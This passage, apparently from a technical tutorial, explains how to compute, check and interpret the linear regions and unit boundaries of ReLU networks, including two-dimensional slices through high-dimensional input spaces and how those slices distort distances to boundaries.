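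Tracking corners becomes impractical even sooner than tracking regions. A box-shaped window in 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, about 10²³⁶, so the algorithm could not finish evaluating its first unit. Some methods avoid corners by describing each region with inequalities and using linear programming (finding the best point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities) to find its neighbours. Gaines and Bi use this approach, as does *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026), whose tool lists all the regions within a bounded part of an input space of any dimension. This makes each region practical to compute but does not reduce the number of regions.

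Even for counting the regions without listing them, a fast algorithm is very unlikely to exist. Stargalla and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for networks with one hidden layer, counting is #P-hard under all six definitions they compare. The class #P contains problems that ask for a number of solutions, such as how many ways there are to satisfy a logical formula. A fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

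Given a set of hyperplanes through the origin, the proof builds a network with one unit per hyperplane, orients the units so that a chosen input turns them all on, and sums their activations. Under every definition of a linear region, this network has exactly one region for each cell formed by the hyperplanes. Counting regions is therefore at least as hard as counting cells, which Linial showed to be #P-complete in 1986.

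With two hidden layers, deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard. With three or more, even approximating the number of regions within an exponentially large factor is NP-hard. Both results apply only to regions defined by the function the network computes, not to activation regions, which are the pieces that polygon splitting produces. Deciding whether there is more than one activation region is trivial, because there is whenever any first-layer unit has a nonzero weight. The approximation result also does not establish a limit on counting polygons.

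These hardness results all depend on letting the number of inputs grow. With two inputs, m first-layer units make at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions, and each later layer of m units divides each existing region into at most that many pieces. For a fixed depth, the total number of regions therefore grows at most polynomially in m.

Stargalla and colleagues show that, given one activation pattern, computing the dimension of its region or finding that the region is empty takes only polynomial time. The exact region around one photograph can therefore be computed, even though listing all the regions is infeasible. To draw the regions, researchers usually compromise by restricting the network to a plane through the input space, which turns it into a network with two inputs. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists higher-dimensional slices as future work for SplineCam.

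### Rounding errors

Exact algorithms are still subject to rounding error. Most trained weights are stored in single precision, which has about seven significant digits, so the first step is to convert them to double precision, which has about sixteen. SplineCam uses double precision for most of its calculations, although this takes considerably more memory.

The classic numerical problem is finding where two nearly parallel boundaries cross. Suppose one boundary is y = 0 and another is y = 0.000001x + δ. They cross at x = −1,000,000δ, so an error of 10⁻⁷ in δ, typical of single precision, moves the crossing by 0.1, while in double precision the shift is around 10⁻¹⁰. The drawn lines hardly change in either case, because the two boundaries almost coincide near the crossing. But the error can add or remove a sliver from the list of polygons, or separate two regions that should touch, so a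 region count from the same run can be wrong even when the plot is right.

Exactly parallel lines cause no errors in polygon splitting, because the splitting loop computes a crossing only on an edge whose ends have opposite signs. In the polygon 110, for example, the boundary of v is parallel to that of h₃, and computing the intersection of the two lines directly would mean dividing by zero.

Coincident boundaries cause problems. The thin upright strip comes from two first-layer units that share the line x = 0.015. After the first unit's cut, z for the second should be exactly zero at the new corners. In floating-point arithmetic it may come out as ±10⁻¹⁶, and the wrong sign makes the program cut off a polygon about 10⁻¹⁶ wide. Even with the right sign, the loop saves no segment for the second unit's boundary, because that unit's z never changes sign inside a polygon. Outlining the union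 of the polygons where the unit is on recovers the missing line.

A tolerance prevents most slivers. If every corner on one side of a proposed cut is closer to the boundary than, say, 10⁻¹⁰ of the window's width, the algorithm leaves the polygon whole and assigns it to the other side. The test should use the distance |z|/‖g‖, where g is the local gradient, and not z alone. Deleting tiny polygons after the cut is worse because it leaves holes in the tiling. The computed coordinates of a shared corner may also differ slightly between neighbouring polygons, so segments should be joined when their ends are close, even if they are not equal.

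Masden's method is more robust on this point because it creates each corner as the intersection of known boundaries, so it records the zeros in the sign sequence without recomputing them. The remaining signs are correct as long as rounding errors are small compared with the regions. This condition is the main limit on every method here, and they all miss regions smaller than the rounding error.

In practice, the search does sometimes seem to miss a region. A one-layer network with 3 inputs and 16 units in general position has exactly 697 regions, but Gaines and Bi report a mean of 696.80 with a standard deviation of 0.45. One run in five missing a single region would give these figures. Rounding error is still the most likely explanation, even though their search relaxes one inequality at a time to guard against it.

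### Checking the result

Testing random points is the best general check because it compares the polygons with the network itself. You can draw, say, 10,000 points in the window and run the original network on each in evaluation mode. For each point, you then find the polygon that contains it and compare the polygon's activation pattern and the output of its stored map with the network's. Any disagreement away from a boundary means there is a bug. Disagreements within rounding distance of a boundary are expected, particularly if the original network runs in single precision.

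The sample also gives a rough check on areas. In the example, v is active in 6.5/36 of the window, or 18.1%. About 1,806 of the 10,000 points should therefore activate it, with a standard deviation of 38, so a count of 1,500 would indicate an error.

Random points often miss small errors. If the program has lost a polygon that covers a millionth of the window, 10,000 random points have a 99% chance of all missing the gap. Two faster tests help. The first checks that the areas of the polygons add up to the area of the window, which exposes gaps and overlaps far too small to find by sampling. The second runs the network once at the centre of every polygon, which tests each pattern and map, however small the polygon.

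The published tools include narrower checks. SplineCam's verification function compares its matrix version of the network with the original on random inputs. This catches wrongly converted layers, but it runs before SplineCam computes any regions, so it doesn't test them. Berzins evaluates the units that should be zero at each corner, and found errors around seven orders of magnitude smaller than the window. Berzins notes that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. It shows that the corners found are genuine, but the program may have missed others.

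## Reading the pictures of networks with two inputs

Some features of a response-region plot appear whatever the weights are, such as the straight boundaries of first-layer units. Others result from training, such as a boundary that follows the edge of a class. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know how each feature depends on the weights and what the same plot looked like before training.

| In the picture | In the weights | What to check |
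|---|---|---|
| A line shifts without turning | The bias changed, or all the weights grew or shrank together | Spacing of the level sets |
| A line turns | The ratio between the weights changed | Where the origin lies in the window |
| A boundary has a kink | A unit in an earlier layer switches there | Which earlier line passes through the kink |
| A boundary closes into a loop | Some earlier layer has at least three units | Which side is on |
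| Two lines coincide | In the first layer, weights and biases are proportional | Which side each unit is on |
| No line, on everywhere | The unit passes on its pre-activation unchanged throughout the window | A wider window |
| No line, off everywhere | The unit contributes nothing in the window | Activations at the training points |

### Shifts and turns

A first-layer unit's boundary is the line w₁x + w₂y + b = 0. Changing the bias b shifts this line without turning it. Changing w₁ alone makes the line pivot about the point where it crosses the y-axis, because w₁ has no effect where x = 0.

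A boundary can shift parallel to itself because the bias changed or because both weights were scaled by the same factor. The unit h₃ in the example network has weights (−1, −1), bias 1 and boundary x + y = 1. Raising its bias to 2 moves the boundary to x + y = 2, and so does halving both weights while leaving the bias at 1. These two changes look the same in an animation that shows only boundaries, but the spacing of the level sets stays at 0.707 when the bias is raised and doubles to 1.414 when the weights are halved.

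The position of the origin also affects how a rotation of the weight vector looks in the picture. If the weight vector rotates without changing length and the bias is fixed, the line stays at distance |b|/‖w‖ from the origin and swings around it. The origin is in the middle of the picture if the inputs run from −1 to 1, but in a corner if they run from 0 to 1, and then the same rotation also shifts the part of the line that crosses the middle of the picture.

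Changing a later unit's bias moves each segment of its boundary parallel to itself, and the kinks slide along the earlier units' lines. Raising the bias of v from 2 to 3 enlarges its hexagon, moving the corner at (2, 0) to (3, 0) and the one at (−1, 0) to (−2, 0). The region disappears when the bias is below 1. A later unit's boundary can also move without any change to its own weights if an earlier unit's line moves.

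Two parallel lines mean that two units have proportional weight vectors. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* uses such a pair to solve XOR, where the answer is positive when two inputs differ and negative when they match. With inputs of ±1, the hidden units are p = ReLU(x + y + 1) and q = ReLU(x + y), and the output is 2p − 4q − 1. The hidden units' boundaries, x + y = −1 and x + y = 0, divide the plane into three bands. A hidden unit's boundary is not, in general, a boundary between classes. In this network, the output is positive for x + y between −0.5 and 0.5, so the boundaries between the classes are the lines x + y = −0.5 and x + y = 0.5, where neither hidden unit switches.

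### Kinks and loops

When a later unit's boundary crosses an earlier unit's line, the gradient of the later unit's pre-activation changes only in the direction perpendicular to that line. At (2, 0), for example, the gradient of v's pre-activation changes from (−1, −1) to (−1, 0), so its component along y = 0 stays at −1. Because the component along the line doesn't change, the boundary always continues on the far side. Apart from special cases like the solid triangle described earlier, a boundary that stops in the middle of the window is a plotting error.

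The size of the bend depends on the product of the connecting weight and the length of the earlier unit's weight vector, relative to the gradient before the crossing. Rescaling the earlier unit and compensating in the next layer doesn't change this product. Bends are therefore better evidence of a strong connection than closely spaced level sets are, although a small local gradient can also make a bend sharp.

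A second-layer unit's response region is convex if its weights on the first-layer activations are all negative, as for v. A response region with a dent in it therefore requires at least one positive weight. If the weights are all positive, the silent region is convex, because a sum of ReLUs with positive weights is a convex function. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) gives an example with pre-activation ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(x + y) − 1. The boundary runs straight up from (0.5, −0.5) to (0.5, 0.5) and bends 45 degrees toward the left at both ends, around the silent region.

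A closed loop needs at least three units in some earlier layer. If the first layer has only two and their lines cross, both activations are zero at the crossing. Along any ray from that point, each activation either stays at zero or grows in proportion to the distance, so a second-layer unit's pre-activation changes at a constant rate. For the unit's response region to be bounded, its pre-activation would have to be positive at the crossing and fall along every ray. But it stays constant throughout the unbounded wedge where both first-layer units are off, so the response region is unbounded too. If the two lines are parallel, the region extends forever along them.

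Three units can form a closed boundary, but training doesn't always produce one. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* reports on networks trained to separate a disc from a ring around it. The smallest network that can do this has three hidden units, and it frequently got stuck at 50% accuracy without closing the region. A network with three layers of eight units closed it in fewer epochs (passes through the training data). In a plot of one network trained on this problem, the final class boundary closely followed the boundary of a single second-layer unit. This suggests that the later layers contributed little, though a removal test would be needed to confirm it.

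### Coinciding and missing lines

If two first-layer units have the same boundary and respond on the same side, one's activation is a multiple of the other's, and a single unit could replace both. If they respond on opposite sides, for example with pre-activations u and −u, then ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) is |u|, while ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) is u. The difference has no kink, so later boundaries can cross the shared boundary without bending.

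For units in later layers, coinciding boundaries show only that two pre-activations are zero at the same inputs. Their level sets may differ elsewhere.

Lines can also coincide temporarily. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses two units without biases that learn to reproduce the sum of two others. When the weights start very small, both units first turn towards the direction midway between their two targets, then separate, typically with one going to each target. A plot made between these two stages would show two nearly identical lines. *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018) describes a similar sequence with one input, where boundaries are points. The points move and line up with each other while the training loss stays roughly constant, and the error falls afterwards.

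Some units have no line in the window. First-layer units that are on throughout the window together contribute a single affine function there. A later unit that is on throughout the window outputs its pre-activation, whose slope can still change at the lines of earlier units. A unit that is off throughout the window contributes nothing there, but may be on outside it.

A unit that is off at every training point is a more serious case. The gradient for a first-layer unit's weights is a sum over the training points where the unit is on, so here it is zero. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023), which analyses networks with one hidden layer, assumes that such a unit stays off for the rest of training. Momentum or weight decay can still move the unit's boundary, and a unit in a deeper layer can turn on again if earlier layers change.

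### A network that learns a picture

The GINN report gives the most detailed account of these features during training. Darlow and Storkey trained their network of three layers of 16 units on an image of a bottle with a diamond in the middle. Training ran for about 1.28 million steps, each using 128 random pixel positions, and the learning rate fell gradually to zero. Of the four runs they published, three converged well and one failed. The following observations all come from those four runs, which used one image and one architecture.

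First-layer lines shifted quickly early in training and turned only later. Darlow and Storkey conclude that biases change before weights do. They saw the same order in deeper layers, and apparently more than once within a run. Their explanation is less certain than the shifts themselves, because scaling all of a unit's weights by the same factor also shifts its line without turning it, and deeper boundaries move when earlier units change. Plotting the weights and biases over training would show which change first.

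By the end of training, boundaries in all three layers had settled on corners of the bottle. The architecture largely forces this on any network that fits the image well, because the line between predicted black and predicted white is straight within each linear region and can turn a corner only where some hidden unit switches. Training determined which units' boundaries ended up at the corners, and that these units came from both early and late layers. Third-layer boundaries also bent at first-layer lines. No weight connects those two layers directly, but this happens in any such network because the first layer affects the third through the second.

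Units 2 and 6 in the third layer, which Darlow and Storkey call copycats, started with different boundaries, still differed partway through training, and finished nearly alike. The two-unit theory doesn't explain this, because in that theory the units come together first and separate later. The similar boundaries don't establish that the units had identical roles, since their activations and outgoing weights could still differ.

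Unit 4 of the third layer flipped between two quite different boundaries late in one run, when the learning rate was almost zero. According to the report, the loss did not change, and according to the accompanying blog post, the predicted output did not change "much". A nearly flat pre-activation would explain this. If the bias of v in the example network is 1.001, the response region of v is slightly larger than the central triangle, but its activation is never above 0.001. Lowering the bias to 0.999 removes the whole region and hardly changes the output. Unlike the boundary alone, a plot with level sets would show how small the activation was.

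The failed run did not reproduce the central diamond, although it did better than a good run on the top of the bottle. Darlow and Storkey suggest that its early layers did not capture the image's left-right symmetry, or that its starting weights confined later units to unhelpful areas. They also compare two converged networks and find more symmetric boundaries in the better one. The symmetry may result from the better fit, since an accurate copy of a symmetric image has to bend in symmetric places. One failed run is not enough to decide between these explanations.

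### Twenty units and a circle

Another small network has 20 ReLU units in a single hidden layer. Its author trained it on 1,000 random points from the square between −1 and 1 to classify whether a point lies inside a circle. The circle was meant to cover half the square, but the code compares the squared distance from the centre with the intended radius, √(2/π), instead of the radius squared. The actual radius is therefore 0.89 instead of 0.80, and about 63% of points fall inside. A network that always output "inside" would be right about 63% of the time.

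The author drew a heat map for each unit, and it is easy to mistake these for response regions. They show how the loss at each input would change if the unit's activation were scaled up slightly. By the chain rule, this is

h × a × (p − y),

where h is the activation, a is the unit's output weight for "outside" minus its output weight for "inside", p is the predicted probability of "outside", and y is 1 for points outside the circle and 0 for points inside. The last factor is close to zero wherever the network is confident and correct. The map therefore fades away from the circle even where the unit is strongly on. The factor also changes sign at the circle, so a unit that is on at both sides of it shows a change of colour there that has nothing to do with the unit's own boundary.

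The author interprets units 0, 9, 10 and 19 as a bias that pushes every point towards "inside", while each of the other 16 cuts off an edge of the square and marks it as "outside". The maps support part of this. Each unit's response region is a half-plane, so a unit that is on all the way around the circle must be on throughout the disc. But its activation could still vary across the disc, and a constant contribution would be redundant because the output layer has its own biases. A plot of the activation would show whether these four units are close to constant.

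The code uses the Keras library's default of starting all biases at zero, so every unit's boundary initially passed through the centre of the circle. At that stage, no unit was on throughout the disc or confined to an edge. If the reading is right, training produced both roles.

The author also switched units off at random, without retraining, in 1,000 trials at each of three rates.

| Units kept | Mean loss |
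|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.117 |
| All except unit 14 | 0.119 |
| Three-quarters on average | 0.584 |
| Half on average | 0.878 |
| A quarter on average | 1.028 |

A network that gave "inside" a probability of 63% for every input would have a loss of about 0.66. With half the units missing, the average loss is higher than that, so the damaged networks must often give high probabilities to the wrong answer. This would be expected if large contributions towards "inside" and "outside" normally balance, as the reading implies. But it would also happen in any network with large opposing contributions, whatever the individual units do.

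Unit 14 is one of the units that supposedly cut off an edge, but removing it raises the loss by only 0.002. Other units may cut off nearly the same edge, or unit 14's contribution may always have been small. Either way, the recognisable pattern in its map didn't mean that the network depended on it.

In the trials, when a random subset of units did well, the units left out usually did well too. The author suspects that a good subset has a balance of units covering the top, bottom, left and right. With a single hidden layer, the two subsets' contributions add up to the full network's, so if one subset is balanced, the other tends to be as well. This result fits the reading but doesn't test what any particular unit does. A more direct test would remove the four bias-like units together and plot the errors, which should appear just inside the circle. Removing one important edge-cutter should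 cause errors just outside the circle, in one direction.

### Comparing with the untrained network

An untrained network already has straight boundaries in the first layer, kinked boundaries in later layers and often closed loops. It may also have more lines in the middle of the picture than at the edges, so a central cluster of lines in a trained network's plot is not by itself a sign of learning. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* derives the expected amount of boundary in networks with random weights. For a first-layer unit with two inputs, whose weights and bias come from a standard normal distribution, the formula gives a boundary length of 0.50 per unit of area at the origin and 0.30 at a distance of 1. For 64 such units, the expected total length within a disc of radius 1 is 76.7, and simulations of 40 networks averaged 76.2.

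Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, counted the linear regions in the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1, before and during training. On the moons dataset, the count rose over 100 epochs from 206 to 467 in a network with three layers of 16 units, and from 4,112 to 7,082 in one with three layers of 64. The larger network's count had fallen to 3,803 by epoch 5 before rising. On a dataset of five classes arranged in rings, the counts also roughly doubled.

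With random labels, the result depended on the number of training points. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Expressivity Saturation* (2026), using five random seeds and three layers of 32 units.

| Training points | Regions before training | Regions after 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,925 |
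| 5,000 | 1,151 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 |

Qi and colleagues call the fall "expressivity saturation". With 10,000 points, the network also failed to form a useful class boundary. Each unit whose boundary crosses the window normally adds at least one activation region, so a count of 41 regions implies at most 40 such units. On average, at least 56 of the 96 hidden units were probably either on throughout the window or off throughout it.

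The earlier paper attributes the collapse to inputs too complex for the network's capacity, but the training method matters too. With the same architecture and 5,000 points of the same type of data, the count after 10,000 epochs was 452 with Adam, the usual optimiser, and 962 with plain stochastic gradient descent.

The untrained baseline may come from only one set of starting weights. The 2026 averages before training are identical to the single counts from 2023, and their standard deviations across the five seeds are 3 or less, while separately drawn random networks would normally differ by more. The drop to 41 is too large for this to matter much, but it could matter for smaller changes. On moons, the network with three layers of 32 units went from 1,151 regions to 1,222 in five epochs, and a different random start might have differed by as much.

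A stronger comparison changes only the training. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) did this in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, using 500 random points in two classes and a network of five layers of 32 units. They added a penalty on the size of the pre-activations at the training points, strongest in the early layers and fading to zero by the end of training. Averaged over three seeds, the penalised networks had more linear regions, and their task loss fell faster. The same happened on moons and on the ring-shaped classes. Wei and colleagues also report higher test accuracy, which is hard to interpret for the random points because their classes follow no particular shape.

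Wei and colleagues measured the distance from each training point to each unit's boundary by dividing |z| by the length of the local gradient. They needed the distance because shrinking a unit's weights and bias together makes |z| smaller without moving the boundary. The distances were clearly smaller in the penalised network, so the boundaries had moved closer to the data. Lines crowded around the training points can therefore come from the training objective, even when the data have no shape for the lines to follow.

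## Cutting a two-dimensional slice through a high-dimensional input space

The drawing methods described so far also work for networks with hundreds of inputs if we restrict the network to a plane through its input space. The resulting picture, called a slice, is as exact as a picture of a two-input network. But it covers very little of the space, and most planes make a unit's boundary look much further away than it is.

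### Slices and projections

In a slice, each point in the picture represents one input. A projection flattens inputs from anywhere in the space onto a plane, so many inputs land on the same point. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, note that projections also distort the distances between inputs and make it impossible to recover the original input from its place in the picture.

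Suppose a unit has three inputs and pre-activation z = x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 3. If we project by ignoring x₃, the point (0, 0) represents every input of the form (0, 0, x₃). The unit is on for those with x₃ above 1.5 and off for the others, so no single colour can show its state at that point. In the slice x₃ = 0, the same point represents only the input (0, 0, 0), where z is −3 and the unit is off. The boundary in this slice is the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 3.

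It is easy to mix a slice and a projection in one plot by accident. If someone projects the whole training set onto a slice, a dot can land in the shaded area even though the unit is off for the actual input. Normally only the points used to define the plane lie on it, so any other dots need a warning in the caption. The terms also get confused. Muthivhi and van Zyl call their method a projection, but they evaluate the network on a plane, which makes it a slice.

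### From three data points to a two-input network

Three data points A, B and C that are not on one line define a plane. To draw on it, we need a centre p and two perpendicular directions of length 1, which the Gram–Schmidt process provides:

1. Divide B − A by its length to get the first direction, e₁.
2. Remove from C − A the part that points along e₁: r = (C − A) − [(C − A)·e₁] e₁.
3. Divide r by its length to get the second direction, e₂.
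4. Choose a centre p on the plane.

The point a = (a₁, a₂) in the picture then represents the input p + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂, or p + Ea, where E is the matrix with columns e₁ and e₂. Because e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, the distance between two points in the picture equals the distance between the inputs they represent. Using B − A and C − A directly as axes would stretch and skew the picture.

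One choice for p is the mean of the three points. Hanin and Rolnick use the circumcentre, the point on the plane at equal distance from all three. Measured from A along e₁ and e₂, it lies at

(c/2, (f² + g² − cf)/(2g)),

where c is the length of B − A, f is (C − A)·e₁ and g is the length of r. Muthivhi and van Zyl's supplement gives an equivalent method, but its printed equations apply a factor of ½ twice, which would put the centre halfway between A and the circumcentre.

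Now suppose the first layer has weight matrix W and biases b. On the plane, its pre-activations are

W(p + Ea) + b = (WE)a + (Wp + b).

Substituting the plane x = p + Eu into the first layer's Wx + b gives a layer with two inputs u, weights WE and biases Wp + b. For 64 units and 784 inputs, this replaces 50,176 weights with 128. The later layers stay the same because they only receive the first layer's activations. The resulting two-input network agrees exactly with the original everywhere on the plane, so grid sampling, polygon splitting and edge subdivision work without modification.

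*On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) describes putting an extra linear layer in front of the network, with e₁ and e₂ as its weights and p as its bias. This avoids multiplying the matrices by hand and is also easier for convolutional networks, whose first-layer matrix is rarely stored in full.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses SplineCam to draw a two-dimensional slice of a four-layer ReLU network's input space, and explains that each contiguous line is the boundary of one neuron. One neuron can also produce several separate lines, because its boundary can bend and cross the plane in more than one place.

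### How a slice distorts distance

The slice shows distances between inputs on the plane correctly, but it usually makes a unit's boundary look farther from an input than it is. The nearest point on the boundary is generally off the plane, and the slice shows only where the boundary crosses the plane.

For a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b, the true distance from p to the boundary is D = |w·p + b|/‖w‖. On the slice, the unit's weights are Eᵀw and its bias is w·p + b, so the boundary appears at a distance of |w·p + b|/‖Eᵀw‖. Let n = w/‖w‖ be the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary, and let Pn be its projection onto the plane. Since ‖Eᵀw‖ = ‖w‖‖Pn‖,

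apparent distance = D/‖Pn‖.

In the three-input example, ‖w‖ is 3 and the boundary is 1 unit from the origin. The slice x₃ = 0 keeps only the first two components of n = (1, 2, 2)/3, so ‖Pn‖ is √5/3 ≈ 0.745. In the slice, the boundary is therefore 1/0.745 ≈ 1.34 units from the origin, which matches the distance from (0, 0) to the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 3.

Because ‖Pn‖ is at most 1, a boundary never looks closer in the slice than it is in the full input space. The same factor applies at every point on the plane and also stretches the gaps between level sets, so the unit looks less steep than it is.

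With many inputs, a random plane is unlikely to line up with n. The squared components of n add up to 1, and ‖Pn‖² is 2/d on average, so ‖Pn‖ is typically about √(2/d).

| Inputs | Example | Typical ‖Pn‖ | Boundary looks too far by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | the unit above | 0.82 | 1.2 times |
| 17 | a simulated running robot | 0.34 | 2.9 times |
| 784 | 28 × 28 greyscale image | 0.05 | 20 times |
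| 3,072 | 32 × 32 colour image | 0.026 | 39 times |
| 150,528 | 224 × 224 colour image | 0.0036 | 274 times |

The probability that ‖Pn‖² exceeds s is (1 − s)^(d/2 − 1), so with 784 inputs, 90% of random planes show the boundary at between 11 and 87 times its true distance. If a unit's boundary is 0.5 from an image, only about 2% of random planes through the image show it within a distance of 5. A panel with no line in it is therefore very weak evidence that the boundary is far away.

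Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived the same ratio for the boundaries between classes in a linear classifier. They showed that the nearest boundary point within a random m-dimensional subspace is typically √(d/m) times as far away as the nearest one overall. They then tested this on trained image classifiers, whose boundaries are not flat. For a network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, with subspaces of about eight dimensions, the measured distance averaged 1.05 times the prediction, with a standard deviation of 0.34. The standard deviation fell to 0.06 when the subspace had a quarter of all the dimensions. The rule therefore works well on average for these class boundaries, but the distance within a single low-dimensional slice can be far from the average.

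A slice can also distort the angles between boundaries. Two randomly oriented boundaries in a 784-dimensional input space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but in a random slice they can cross at any angle.

If the plane contains n, ‖Pn‖ is 1 and the distance to the boundary in the slice is correct. For a first-layer unit, this means using its weight vector as one axis. For a later unit, it means using the gradient of its pre-activation at p. The distance is then correct if the nearest point on the boundary lies in the same linear region as p, but may be wrong otherwise because the gradient can change outside that region.

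### Choosing the plane

The best plane depends on the question.

| Plane | Question it suits | Distance to a unit's boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Through three data points | What happens between real inputs, and how does training change it? | Too large, by a different factor for each unit |
| Random directions from one input | How does the unit respond to unstructured noise? | About 20 times too large with 784 inputs |
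| The unit's gradient and one other direction | How close is this input to switching the unit? | Right for a first-layer unit, and locally for a later one |
| Towards the nearest class boundary | How small a change alters the prediction? | Usually too large, because the plane suits the class boundary |

A plane through data points doesn't depend on the network, so it can be used to compare different networks or stages of training. Hanin and Rolnick used the plane through three MNIST images, a 0, a 1 and a 2, to follow a network with three layers of 64 units during training. The linear regions on the plane first expanded and later contracted. The number of regions was roughly the square of the number of units, or about 37,000. Humayun and colleagues used the same plane for two trained MNIST networks. They found 318 regions in a fully connected network and 8,814 in a convolutional network,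 although the convolutional network had fewer parameters.

Muthivhi and van Zyl used slices to compare supervised training with self-supervised training, which learns from unlabelled images. Only their two-input moons experiment used a sampling grid. For MNIST and FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), they took a plane through three images from different classes and computed the regions exactly with SplineCam. These are the results after 100 epochs:

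| Training method | Uses labels | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| Triplet loss | yes | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SupCon | yes | 11,349 | 85.6% | 40,988 | 80.7% |
| SimCLR | no | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo | no | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam | no | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
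| BYOL | no | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised methods need far fewer regions to reach comparable accuracy. SimCLR's results on MNIST fit this conclusion well, but MoCo had more regions than triplet loss on that dataset and was much less accurate. The paper doesn't report how much the region counts vary between planes. Each count combines the boundaries of all the units, so it doesn't show whether any single unit's response region grew or shrank.

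The most practical result may be an early warning that a network is starting to give every image the same representation. After a part of SimSiam that prevents this was removed, only around 5% of the initial regions were left on the plane by about step 150. The spread of the representations, whose fall is the usual warning sign, did not begin to decline steadily until step 400.

Most points on a plane through three images are blends of those images and may not resemble anything in the data. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested whether the choice of points matters for a network that controls a simulated running robot from 17 inputs. Regions were about as fine on planes through three states that the trained robot visited as on planes through three states reached by random actions. But Humayun and colleagues found that an image classifier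 had smaller regions around training and test images than around random points. Centring a slice on real data is therefore safer unless the question is about unusual inputs.

Random planes are useful for estimating averages. Humayun and colleagues drew 20 randomly oriented squares around each of five images and computed the average region size in each square. For each image, this average varied 13 to 30 times less across orientations than individual region sizes varied within a square. They suggest that one slice may be enough for such statistics. The comparison favours that suggestion, because averages over many regions vary less than single regions do. The result also doesn't apply to the shape of one unit's response region, which is not an average.

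To study one unit, the best first axis is the unit's gradient at p. If the unit is in the first layer, its boundary always appears as a straight line perpendicular to this axis, so the slice adds no information about the unit's shape, but it is still useful for showing other units' boundaries and nearby data. A good second axis is the direction to another data point or the weight vector of another first-layer unit. A plane spanned by two first-layer units' weight vectors shows both boundaries at their true distances and crossing at their true angle. The gradient cannot serve as an axis if it is zero at p, as happens for a second-layer unit when every first-layer unit is off.

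Earlier work has chosen slices to study individual units. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* measured the curvature of iso-response surfaces for many model neurons and image planes. In a network whose neurons inhibit one another, the surfaces generally bent away from the origin.

### Directions towards the nearest class boundary

Fawzi and colleagues drew class boundaries on planes with one axis pointing to the nearest boundary point and the other in a random direction. The boundaries were nearly straight except where boundaries of different classes met. The two axes had very different ranges, so readers can't judge angles and bends in these pictures by eye.

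Paiton and colleagues extended this approach from one nearest direction to as many as 50. They used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour images in ten classes) and 100 test images that the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that altered the predicted class, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions. The search kept every pixel within its valid range. To see what happened between these directions, they also tested 100 random combinations in each subspace and located the class boundary along each one.

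The boundary stayed close in many directions at once. Going by the accuracies Paiton and colleagues report, a change of length 0.25 altered the ordinary network's prediction for 98 of the 100 images along the first direction and 89 along the tenth. For an adversarially trained network, whose training data included such altered images, the figures were 12 and 0. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions. They take this as evidence against isolated points or sharp spikes in the boundary as the source of these errors.

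They also measured how much the boundary curves, using 10 directions for each of 50 images. The networks here used ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because the flat pieces of a ReLU network's boundary have no curvature. The boundary curved much more within the subspaces found by the search than within random ones. Random subspaces also made the ordinary and adversarially trained networks look more alike than they were. One likely reason is that a random direction mixes many directions of positive and negative curvature, which partly cancel. A nearly straight line in a random slice is therefore poor evidence that the whole boundary is nearly flat.

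All of these measurements concern the boundaries between classes, which Paiton and colleagues distinguish from the response surfaces of individual neurons. A hidden unit's boundary could be much closer to an image than the class boundary is, or much further away. One could adapt the search to hidden units by looking for the smallest change to the image that switches a chosen unit on or off.

### Where the plane leaves the valid inputs

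Only part of the plane contains valid images, because pixel values have limits. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the valid part is where 0 ≤ pᵢ + (Ea)ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i. This region is a convex polygon, which the polygon-cutting routine can find by treating each limit as one more line. If the network expects rescaled pixels, the limits must be rescaled in the same way.

For a plane through three images, this polygon can be small. Every point inside the triangle ABC is a weighted average of the three images, so its pixels are all valid. Outside the triangle, at least one image has a negative weight. If that image has a bright pixel where the other two are black, the pixel's value falls below 0. Handwritten digits of different shapes normally have such pixels, so the triangle usually contains all the valid inputs. The triangle fills at most about 32% of the smallest square that contains the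 circle through the three images, so at least two-thirds of a picture cropped to that square shows the network's response to invalid inputs.

Planes in random or gradient directions are worse for these digits because an MNIST image has hundreds of black pixels, and almost any step pushes some of them below 0. The valid area can therefore shrink to the single point p. Shading the rest of the plane would be accurate but useless, so contours of the largest amount by which any pixel leaves its range are more informative. A step of length 1 in a random direction changes a typical pixel by only about 0.036, which may not matter much.

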